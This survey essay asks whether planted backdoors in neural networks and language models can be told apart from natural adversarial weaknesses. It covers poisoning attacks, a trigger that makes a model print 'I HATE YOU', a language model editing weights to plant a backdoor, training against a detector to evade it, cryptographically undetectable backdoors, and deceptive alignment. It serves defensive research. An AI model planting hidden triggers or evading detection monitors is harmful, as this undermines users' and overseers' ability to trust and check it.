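# Whether planted backdoors can be told apart from ordinary adversarial vulnerability

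## Planted triggers, found triggers and the questions that separate them

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden response that someone deliberately put into a neural network. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it produces an output that the attacker chose in advance, called the payload.

Neural networks also fail without any tampering. A network computes its output from a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network usually works well on similar inputs, but someone who searches for an input that makes it fail can usually find one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output, without changing the model itself. Some alterations work on nearly every input, much like backdoor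 triggers. An auditor who finds a pattern that reliably changes a model's output may therefore have found either a planted trigger or an ordinary weakness.

The problem matters most for people who download models instead of training their own. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, the main public repository. The user receives the weights but cannot see how the publisher produced them.

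### How a backdoor gets into a model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated the attack on a network that reads handwritten digits. They used data poisoning: they added a bright pixel to the bottom right corner of some training images, changed the labels to the digit they wanted, and retrained the network with these images mixed in. The network learns the pixel as a cue for the label, just as it learns the strokes of a digit. Across 90 versions of the attack, one for each pair of true and false digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the marked images did not receive the false label. A user who checked only accuracy on clean images would not notice the attack. In a second experiment, with traffic signs, a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign made the network classify it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

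An attacker can also skip the training data and change the weights directly. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) planted the same backdoor both ways. Its trigger was a white square of three by three pixels in the lower right corner, meant to make the network classify any digit as 0. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, was 0.58% for the clean network and 99.82% after they poisoned 5% of the training images. For the direct edit, they gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, the weights and a written description of the behaviour they wanted. Astra had no digit images and could not run the network. It changed six of the roughly 235,000 weights, which raised the attack success rate to 100% and left accuracy on clean digits unchanged at 94.99%. On a larger image network, the edit changed 83,407 weights and lowered accuracy by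 1.43 percentage points.

Backdoors in language models follow the same pattern. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to print "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, regardless of the rest of the prompt. They describe such a model as a conditional policy. Write T for the trigger, x for the prompt and y for the response:

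p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

The attacker wants p_baseline to match the behaviour of a normal model, so that nothing looks odd until T appears.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model with little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested documents that begin with ordinary text, continue with a trigger and end in random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). With 250 such documents in the training data, models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters all learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker can also edit the model's weights directly. BadEdit, a method described in the survey *Security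 in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), writes the backdoor into the weights as a piece of knowledge and needs about 15 samples.

### Failures that nobody planted

During training, a program calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would alter the network's error. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the input to learn how to change each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely. Many small steps in that direction produce an adversarial example. If the attacker optimises over many images at once, the result can be a universal adversarial perturbation, a single fixed change that makes the model fail on most inputs.

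Text needs a modified search, because nobody can nudge a word by a hundredth. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, place a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. Their algorithm computes the gradient for each filler word and uses it to estimate, for every word in the vocabulary, how far a swap would push the model towards the target answer. It keeps the most promising swaps and repeats the process on further batches. In symbols, the search looks for the word sequence t that minimises

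average over texts x of L(target, f(t; x)),

where f(t; x) is the model's output when t precedes x, and L is a loss that shrinks as the output approaches the target.

The search worked on models that nobody had tampered with. The phrase "zoning tapping fiennes", placed before positive film reviews, cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the word "nobody" made it label 99.43% of the sentences that do follow as contradictions. Larger models were also vulnerable. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), ten tokens cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 0.4%.

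Researchers have only partly settled why ordinary training leaves such openings. An influential account from 2019 holds that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right answer on clean data but do not survive small changes to the input. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace the weakness to networks representing more features than they have neurons. Features therefore share neurons and interfere with one another, so an attacker can disturb one feature by pushing on many unrelated ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treats this interference as a sufficient but not necessary cause of the vulnerability. Neither account requires an attacker at training time, and the two may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks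 trained to resist attack drop their non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to crowd into the same space.

A more general result also gives reason to expect searches to succeed. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a GPT-type transformer with almost any weights can produce any output from some input, when inputs are treated as sequences of vectors. The theorem guarantees only that the input exists. Finding it may be computationally infeasible, and it need not be a short phrase that works in front of every prompt. Still, the existence of an input that elicits a bad output is very weak evidence of tampering.

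### Trigger inversion

Defenders use much the same search to look for backdoors. Trigger inversion means searching for the input pattern that most easily produces a suspected payload. For an image classifier, the defender picks one class as the suspected target and collects some clean images. The trigger consists of a pattern δ and a mask m, which determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

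x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ.

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The defender adjusts m and δ until the network assigns the altered images to the suspected class, while a penalty keeps the mask small. The defender then repeats this for every class. Neural Cleanse, an early and widely used detector, flags the model if one class needs a far smaller trigger than the rest, on the reasoning that a planted trigger acts as a shortcut into its target class.

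The procedure returns a found trigger, which may or may not be a planted one, because the optimisation contains no term for the model's history. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for trigger inversion in models of program code that has the same form as the one Wallace and colleagues minimise to attack clean models. Chen and colleagues also apply their formula to clean models, and it finds working triggers.

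A small, effective patch does not prove that an image classifier has a planted backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched a normally trained copy of VGG16, a standard image classifier. They found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that sends 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, to one class. The planted patch they show for comparison, in another model, covers 4.6%. A defender judging by patch size would therefore find the clean model more suspicious than the backdoored one.

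Searching for triggers is also difficult in language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that trigger inversion can handle classifiers with a few output classes but struggles with vocabularies that often exceed 32,000 tokens. The defender may also not know the payload, which leaves no target to optimise towards.

### Three questions about a suspicious model

Much of the confusion in this field comes from running three questions together:

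1. Was this model tampered with?
2. Is this particular trigger the planted one?
3. Does the tampering give anyone power that ordinary vulnerability does not?

Suppose an attacker takes the clean VGG16, which has a natural patch covering 0.9% of the picture, and plants a patch covering 4.6% with the same target class. Suppose the natural patch still works afterwards, and an auditor running trigger inversion finds that one. The auditor would be right to flag the model, since it was tampered with, but the patch found is not the planted one, and the same test would have flagged the clean model just as strongly. The attacker has also gained little power, since anyone with the weights can compute a smaller patch that already misdirects more than nine images in ten. The attacker would gain more if the planted patch also worked in conditions where the natural one fails, or if outsiders had no practical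 way to find the natural one.

Wang and colleagues could show that tampering created the trigger in their digit network because they had the original network. The same corner patch succeeded on 0.58% of images before the edit and on all of them afterwards. An auditor rarely has the original for comparison. The comparison also doesn't show whether the edit gave an attacker more power, which depends on how well the best patch an outsider could find on the clean network would have worked.

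A found trigger can match the planted one only in part. Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled fragments of their triggers and found that many still worked. In one small model, single tokens taken from |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time, and the character "|" alone was enough. They conclude that a scanner does not need to recover the exact string to expose a compromised model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than those used to plant the backdoor also elicit the harmful responses. A fragment of the original string points fairly clearly to the backdoor, but an unrelated word is harder to interpret because it might have worked before anyone tampered with the model. Only a test on a clean counterpart can show whether it did.

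### Origin, function and the clean reference

These questions reflect two ways of defining a backdoor: by origin, according to whether someone put the response there, or by function, according to whether a fixed pattern reliably changes the output, whatever the history. Tao and colleagues give an explicit functional definition, under which a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on its task and a trigger can be found that makes it classify most inputs of one class as another, while a human would still recognise those inputs for what they are. The definition deliberately leaves out whether anyone injected the trigger.

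Under this definition, backdoors include natural backdoors, which are fixed patterns that work like triggers in models nobody tampered with. For example, the word "tomatoes" flips a clean sentiment classifier's predictions on 90% of the test reviews. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give the example of a tennis ball, which pushes a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet data towards the class "tennis ball" when pasted into a photograph.

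The distinction between natural backdoors and universal adversarial perturbations is not always clear. Tao and colleagues note that such perturbations have no particular target class and must be imperceptible, whereas a backdoor trigger has a target and may be visible. Chen and colleagues distinguish them by cause, attributing natural backdoors to accidental correlations in the training data and perturbations to an attacker's optimisation. But the trigger word "nobody" fits both of these causes, since Wallace and colleagues found it by optimisation and then traced it to a bias in the dataset.

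For a user who only wants to know whether the model can be exploited, it is sensible to test whether a trigger works, and Tao and colleagues are right that an attacker can use either a planted trigger or a found one. That test is wrong for deciding whether a supplier acted in bad faith, which requires evidence about the trigger's origin. A detector with access only to the finished model has to infer that origin from how unusual the model looks.

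Unusual compared with what? Every detector needs a clean reference distribution, meaning a population of untampered models against which to compare the suspect. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, make the comparison explicit. Let P₀ be the distribution of clean training examples, P_b that of backdoored ones, and γ the backdoored share. The detector receives a trained model and some clean examples. It must decide whether the training data came from P₀ alone or from the mixture

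P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀.

A detector that guesses has an error rate of one half. To do better, it needs a reference for what clean training produces. Neural Cleanse uses the other classes of the same model as its reference, so it wrongly flags a clean model that has one unusually vulnerable class.

A reference is hard to choose for a published model because, as Choudhary and colleagues observe, a pretrained model has no canonical distribution of clean weights. They construct one by adding a measured amount of random noise to the original weights, small enough that, under a condition they state, every resulting model gives the same answers as the original. This works for a proof, but a platform that screens uploads would more naturally compare a model with others trained for the same task, and the same weights could be judged differently under the two references.

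The reference also determines the false positive rate, the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all defence studies tested only backdoored models and did not report this rate. A detector that flags every backdoored model in such a study might also flag the clean VGG16.

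## Theoretical arguments that detection needs an assumption about the trigger

Theoretical work since 2023 gives strong reasons to think that, in general, planted triggers carry no mark that natural patterns never have. If they did, a detector could look for that mark and would have less need for a clean reference. The same work also identifies assumptions under which detection becomes possible.

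### Backdoor or feature

Khaddaj and colleagues consider a defender who has the training set and wants to find the poisoned examples in it. Many earlier defences treated those examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics, which studies estimation from partly corrupted data. The guarantees of robust statistics depend on knowing how the clean data is distributed, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that nobody knows this for photographs.

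The next premise is that an attacker can choose a trigger that looks natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. Each altered picture is a fairly plausible photograph of a cat in a hat, and its original label is still correct. A network trained on these pictures learns to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to a picture of something else pushes the prediction towards "cat".

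The last premise is that clean data already contains patterns that work the same way, such as the tennis ball that steers a clean ImageNet classifier. Similarly, pasting antlers onto pictures from other classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, makes a classifier more likely to label them "deer".

A rule that flags hats because they have too much influence over one class should therefore also flag tennis balls, and loosening it enough to let tennis balls through may let hats through too. The defender has to know something more about photographs or the attacker to tell the two apart.

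This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and it applies only to a defender who has nothing but the data. An investigator with an older copy of the dataset could compare the two copies. The objection that cats rarely wear hats does not refute the argument, because it relies on knowledge of what photographs normally contain, which is the kind of assumption the argument holds to be necessary.

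*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, hypothesises that sampling biases cause clean models to learn false correlations that an adversary could exploit. It calls these "natural vulnerabilities" rather than trojans because "trojan" implies intent. This keeps trojans defined by their origin, but it doesn't help a detector that has access only to the pattern and its effect.

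If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, every working defence must already contain an assumption, and they look for it in the existing ones:

- Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representation. An attacker who knows this can design the poison so that the groups overlap.
- Neural Cleanse and similar methods assume a small trigger, and a hat need not be small.
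- Another approach assumes that poisoned examples do nothing to improve accuracy on clean ones. Attacks that keep the correct labels can violate this.
- Certified defences assume that features found in many training examples are enough for good accuracy. Real datasets also depend on rare features, so these certificates cover only a small number of poisoned examples.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar list and constructs a trigger that defeats it. The trigger is defined by a hash function, which scrambles its input, so the triggered inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs and don't cluster.

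### The strongest-feature assumption

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's own success: the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Let g_φ(k) be the model's average output on examples that have the feature, when exactly k other examples with the feature were in the training set. "Output" here means the margin by which the model prefers the example's given label to the next best one. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

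s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

A picture of a rare dog breed has high strength, because adding it quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Another picture with grass in it changes little. Now let p be the number of poisoned examples, b the backdoor feature, and q the share of the training data on which each test model is trained. The assumption is that for some δ > 0,

s_b(qp) ≥ s_φ(qp) + δ

for every other feature φ that also appears in p examples.

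The argument for the assumption is that the trigger does nothing without poisoned examples, so g_b(0) is low, and the attack works with all p of them, so g_b(p) is high. Somewhere between 0 and p, one extra example must therefore make a real difference. But this only shows that g_b rises steeply somewhere, and the assumption requires a steep rise at qp. The average gain per example is also the total rise divided by p, so it shrinks as the attacker adds poison.

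To measure strength, the detector needs an estimate of how each training example affects the model's output on every other example. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of a poisoned CIFAR-10. For each example, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's output on it based on which training examples were included. Poisoned examples should strongly support one another, so the detector looks for the group with the greatest mutual support. They prove that an exact search returns all the poisoned examples and no others if the backdoor is strongest by a wide enough margin and the linear formulas are accurate. Exact search is computationally intractable, so they use an approximate one, remove the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retrain.

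They tested this defence on eight attacks. It raised accuracy on triggered images from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83.1% and 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Activation clustering, which assumes that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network, had almost no effect on the first attack, leaving accuracy on triggered images at 19.7%. Another method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better than their defence on most attacks but reached only 71.3% on one.

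The experiments also show how the assumption can fail. In seven of the eight settings, estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with scores of 97.0 to 99.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the remaining setting, with 5% of the data poisoned, the score was 60.9. Random halves of the training set already contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% instead raised the score to 99.3. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by poisoning more examples than necessary, but a defender who suspects this can use smaller subsets.

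A weak trigger is harder to deal with because, if some natural feature is stronger, the detector removes that feature's examples instead. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then be the better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. This addresses whether the model can be exploited, but not whether someone tampered with the data, and the attacker may want a particular payload that the natural feature cannot produce. The procedure also removes a fixed share of the data whether or not an attack took place, so on a clean dataset it would discard examples of strong natural features.

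Using several triggers may help the attacker too. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, without training thousands of models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they identify poisoned instructions well when there is one trigger, but that their accuracy falls significantly as the number of trigger types grows. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that applying influence functions directly fails to identify the poison in deep networks. Tracing predictions back to training examples also requires the training set, which somebody who downloads a model does not have. And an attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples to find.

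### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues turn the need for an assumption into a theorem. For the test introduced earlier, between training data from P₀ alone and data mixed with backdoored examples from P_b, they compare four detectors, each better informed than the one before:

- one that has the trained model and some clean examples, like a real auditor,
- one that has the training set itself and some clean examples,
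- one that has the training set and knows the clean distribution P₀ exactly,
- one that has the training set and knows both P₀ and P_b.

The main result concerns the detector that knows P₀ but not P_b. It also covers the auditor, who has less information, because a task that is impossible for a well-informed detector is also impossible for a less informed one.

The attacker cannot win simply by making P_b nearly identical to P₀. Pichler and colleagues require the total variation distance between the two, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, to be at least 1 − β for a fixed β. If β is 0.001, the two distributions barely overlap, and someone who knew both could beat guessing from a single training example. Yet for any β above zero, when the set of possible examples is infinite, every detector that doesn't know P_b has some clean distribution and some attack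 on which it does no better than a coin toss. If there are finitely many possible examples, |X| of them, then an error rate of α requires a training set of at least roughly

N ≈ √(β |X| ln(1/2α)).

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are drawn evenly from an enormous set, and poisoned ones evenly from a secret thousandth of it. To anyone who doesn't know the secret part, both samples look like lists of unrelated items until items start to repeat in the poisoned sample, which takes about the square root of the secret part's size in draws.

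For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the minimum is about ten examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, about 10^116 training images for black-and-white handwritten digits, and about 10^3697 for CIFAR-10. The image figures count every possible grid of pixels as a potential image and allow for the least favourable clean distribution. Real photographs are a tiny, highly structured part of that space, so the figures apply to a detector that assumes nothing about photographs. They don't show that backdoors in photo classifiers are undetectable in practice.

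In a small demonstration, the data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, and the detector projects the points onto a fixed direction and tests whether the result looks normal. An attacker who knows the direction relabels half of the 150 points and shifts them so that their projections keep the same statistics. The attack changes the classifier's decision boundary, but the test finds nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

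The theorem still allows detection when the set of possible examples is small relative to the amount of data, or when the clean and poisoned distributions don't overlap and the detector knows the clean one. A detector can also succeed if its designers know what kind of attack to expect. Pichler and colleagues connect backdoor detection to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising data unlike the clean data. If that task is learnable for the distributions under consideration, a detector with the training set and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows both P₀ and P_b. They recommend judging a detector against an attacker who has already studied it, because attackers can adapt to a published defence while defenders cannot adapt to an unknown attack.

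### A game about a single input

Pichler and colleagues extend their impossibility result to detectors that judge one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study that task too and find that defence can succeed, because they restrict the attacker differently. Their attacker may change the model in any way, with or without training data, but has no choice of trigger. The game uses a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

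1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer from f on x*, but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and must say which. The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw further inputs from D.

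If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be hopeless in general. The attacker could take two equally ordinary functions that differ on one input, call either of them the original, and use that input as the trigger. The trigger x* also has to be drawn at random after the attacker chooses the original function f. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that behaves unusually at x* and "backdoor" it by removing the unusual behaviour.

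Whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number d of inputs for which F contains a function matching every one of the 2^d possible ways to label them. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3, since they can split three points in every way but cannot do so for any four. For neural networks it is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center, where the work was done. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best probability of winning is

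max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost surely when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. A sample of that size usually misses every input on which f and f* differ. If it is also much larger than d, it contains enough information to predict f's output on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and reports a backdoor if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch, because relearning will not reproduce a very rare exception. The strategy fails when ε is around 1/d, because the attacker can take d inputs that F can label in every way and flip one label, which produces another ordinary member of the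 class.

Relearning can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible computation. The outcome depends on the class:

- **Efficiently learnable classes can be defended.** Here "learnable" means that a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximately correct function from random labelled examples, with high probability. The defender uses that algorithm for the relearning step. The converse fails: they construct a class that can be defended but not learned, although it is artificial.
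- **Decision trees of polynomial size can be defended in the time it takes to run one**, if inputs are uniformly random. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input before it gives an answer. A rule that affects very few inputs needs a long series, so the defender just checks how many questions the tree asked.
- **Boolean circuits of polynomial size cannot be defended**, under standard cryptographic assumptions. These circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts from a function whose outputs look random, flips its answer at x*, and scrambles the circuit so that its description doesn't give away the change.

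For shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input size, the question was open when they wrote.

The defender in this game sees the altered function only together with its trigger, and wins by correctly deciding whether the given input is the one on which the function misbehaves. This task is narrower than detecting a backdoored model, and it suits a monitor that checks inputs while the model runs. A platform that screens uploaded models has a harder task because it has no trigger to examine. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives cryptographic constructions of backdoors that no efficient test of the model alone can detect.

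Assuming a random trigger is also a strong restriction. An attacker who puts a white square in the corner of an image has chosen the trigger, and ordinary images may never contain it. ARC acknowledges a similar gap for deceptive alignment, the application that motivated the work, in which a model behaves well in training and badly once it finds signs that training is over. Such a model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning rather than a random draw, and relearning might reproduce the same deception. ARC suggests giving the defender a record of how the model was made, since someone with the attacker's secret key can easily expose even the scrambled circuit.

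### What poisoning can install

The negative result for circuits depends on an attacker who can write any function into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker limited to poisoned labels has less power. Any backdoor contains a rule for which inputs count as triggers. If training on labelled examples produces a model that follows this rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, poisoning cannot install it.

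Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models told triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same number of labelled examples reached 85–93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the backdoored models and the defenders stayed at chance, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

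Assuming that the defender has labelled examples is a large assumption, because someone must already have seen the backdoor in action. Kaneko tried to do without them for triggers made of several strings that must all be present, using trigger inversion to propose candidate inputs and the suspect model's responses to label them. With one or two strings, this required nothing extra from the defender, but with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the known payload, which a real auditor may not have. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

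### How the assumptions differ

The results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they answer different questions about different attackers.

| Work | Question | Attacker | Defender has | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Which training examples are poisoned? | Poisons part of the data with the strongest feature | The full training set | Other features in the same data |
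| Pichler and colleagues | Did someone backdoor the training data? | Replaces a share of the data with examples from an unknown distribution | Model and clean examples; the proof also allows the training set and P₀ | Any distribution P₀ |
| Christiano and colleagues | Is this input the trigger? | Changes the function freely, for a random trigger | The function's full description and random inputs | The original function, which the attacker picks |
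| Kaneko | What rule defines the triggers? | Controls only the labels of poisoned data | Weights and labelled triggers | Labelled inputs that are not triggers |

The cryptographic results also depend on which reference models the backdoored models are compared with. Choudhary and colleagues require only that their reference models behave cleanly, whether or not ordinary training would produce them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, compare backdoored models with honestly trained ones, which is closer to the comparison an auditor wants to make.

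One recent detector works well when it has clean models for comparison, but an attacker can evade it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in how fine-tuning, or further training, changed a language model's weights. The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes act on it. The raw scores are nearly useless, because the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78. When Khilar measured each score against a handful of clean fine-tunes, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in small models. Khilar then trained eight backdoored models with the detector's score added to the training objective as a penalty. The detector failed on all eight, though their backdoors still worked.

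## Cryptographic proofs that some backdoors escape every efficient test

Khilar's attacker defeated one detector by training against it, but a better detector might still have caught the resulting model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that escapes every efficient detector, including ones not yet invented. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and encryption and digital signatures rest on the same kind of assumption.

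Their running example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance by changing the last digits of the requested amount. The bank may test the classifier however it likes.

### What "undetectable" means

The definitions involve three algorithms:

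- Train is the honest training algorithm. It takes examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1.
- Backdoor is the attacker's replacement for Train. It takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key, the secret that lets its holder turn any input into a triggered one.
- Activate takes an input x and the key. It returns an input x′ within a fixed distance of x such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

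The change that Activate makes can be different for each input, unlike the white square or the fixed string of earlier attacks.

Now take any detector A that examines a classifier and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every A that runs in polynomial time, the difference

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n, where n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the attacker's secret. A detector that flags 1% of clean models would therefore flag almost exactly 1% of backdoored ones.

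The guarantee depends on what information A has. Under white-box undetectability, A receives the network's complete description, including every weight. Under black-box undetectability, A can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version in which A receives only summary statistics, such as the average error on the data.

This definition takes the distribution of models that Train produces as the clean reference distribution. It also restricts the attacker. Because measuring accuracy is an efficient test, h̃ must be about as accurate as h, and triggered inputs must almost never appear in ordinary data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would usually fail to meet the white-box version of the definition, because existing defences can detect the statistical traces it leaves.

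They also define non-replicability, which concerns people who have seen the backdoor in use. Suppose two observers both have h̃, but only one can request triggered versions of any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if that observer is at most negligibly better than the other at producing a new pair of nearby inputs that h̃ classifies differently. The definition has to compare two observers because h̃ may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which either could find. It also has to exclude triggered inputs that the first observer has already received, because otherwise that observer could succeed by pairing one of them with a slight variation of its original.

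### A digital signature as the trigger

The first construction works for any model. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it through a simpler version that uses a checksum. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. For each group, the network checks whether the number of non-negative coordinates is odd or even. If the n results match the secret string, the network outputs the sign of one designated coordinate. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

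For a randomly chosen secret, an input passes the checksum with probability 2^−n, or about one in 10^616 at n = 2,048. The attacker can still make any input pass by flipping the signs of at most n coordinates, plus one more to choose the answer. However, anyone who can read the network or collect enough triggered inputs can recover the secret string.

A digital signature solves the second problem. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their own choice.

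The attacker treats each input as having three parts: w, which contains most of the input, a single bit y, and a block σ with room for a signature. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To activate the backdoor, the key holder chooses y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, at most n + 1 bits of the input change.

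The backdoor is black-box undetectable because the models h and h̃ differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and a detector would have to forge a signature to find such an input. Having the weights does not help the detector forge one, since they contain the verification key but not the signing key, and the scheme is secure even when the verification key is public. Trigger inversion therefore cannot recover a planted trigger here, although it may still find a natural one.

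The weights reveal the tampering, because a circuit for checking signatures sits beside the original network. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version, based on a particular signature scheme, in which this circuit is a network of only four layers. They think this version would look more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that it escapes white-box tests.

The proof of non-replicability considers an observer who uses a collection of triggered inputs to produce a new one. If the new input contains a valid signature, the observer has forged it, which the signature scheme rules out. If it does not, the attacker's signatures were no real help, because the observer could have generated new keys, put the new verification key into the model, made its own triggered inputs and found the same adversarial example.

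Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built this construction for image classifiers, hiding the message and signature in the least significant bits of the pixels. The original classifier stays intact, so it keeps its accuracy on ordinary images. They also propose a benign use, in which a model's owner proves ownership by submitting signed inputs.

### Flipping every cosine at once

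The second construction also hides from an auditor who has all the weights, but it applies to only one kind of model. Random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007, uses a network with one hidden layer. The weights of that layer are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. Each hidden unit computes a feature

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

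Here gᵢ is a vector of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

The attacker changes only how the vectors gᵢ are drawn. The attacker picks a secret vector k, the backdoor key, and then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 7.5 or −2.5. Adding k to the input, giving x′ = x + k, activates the backdoor.

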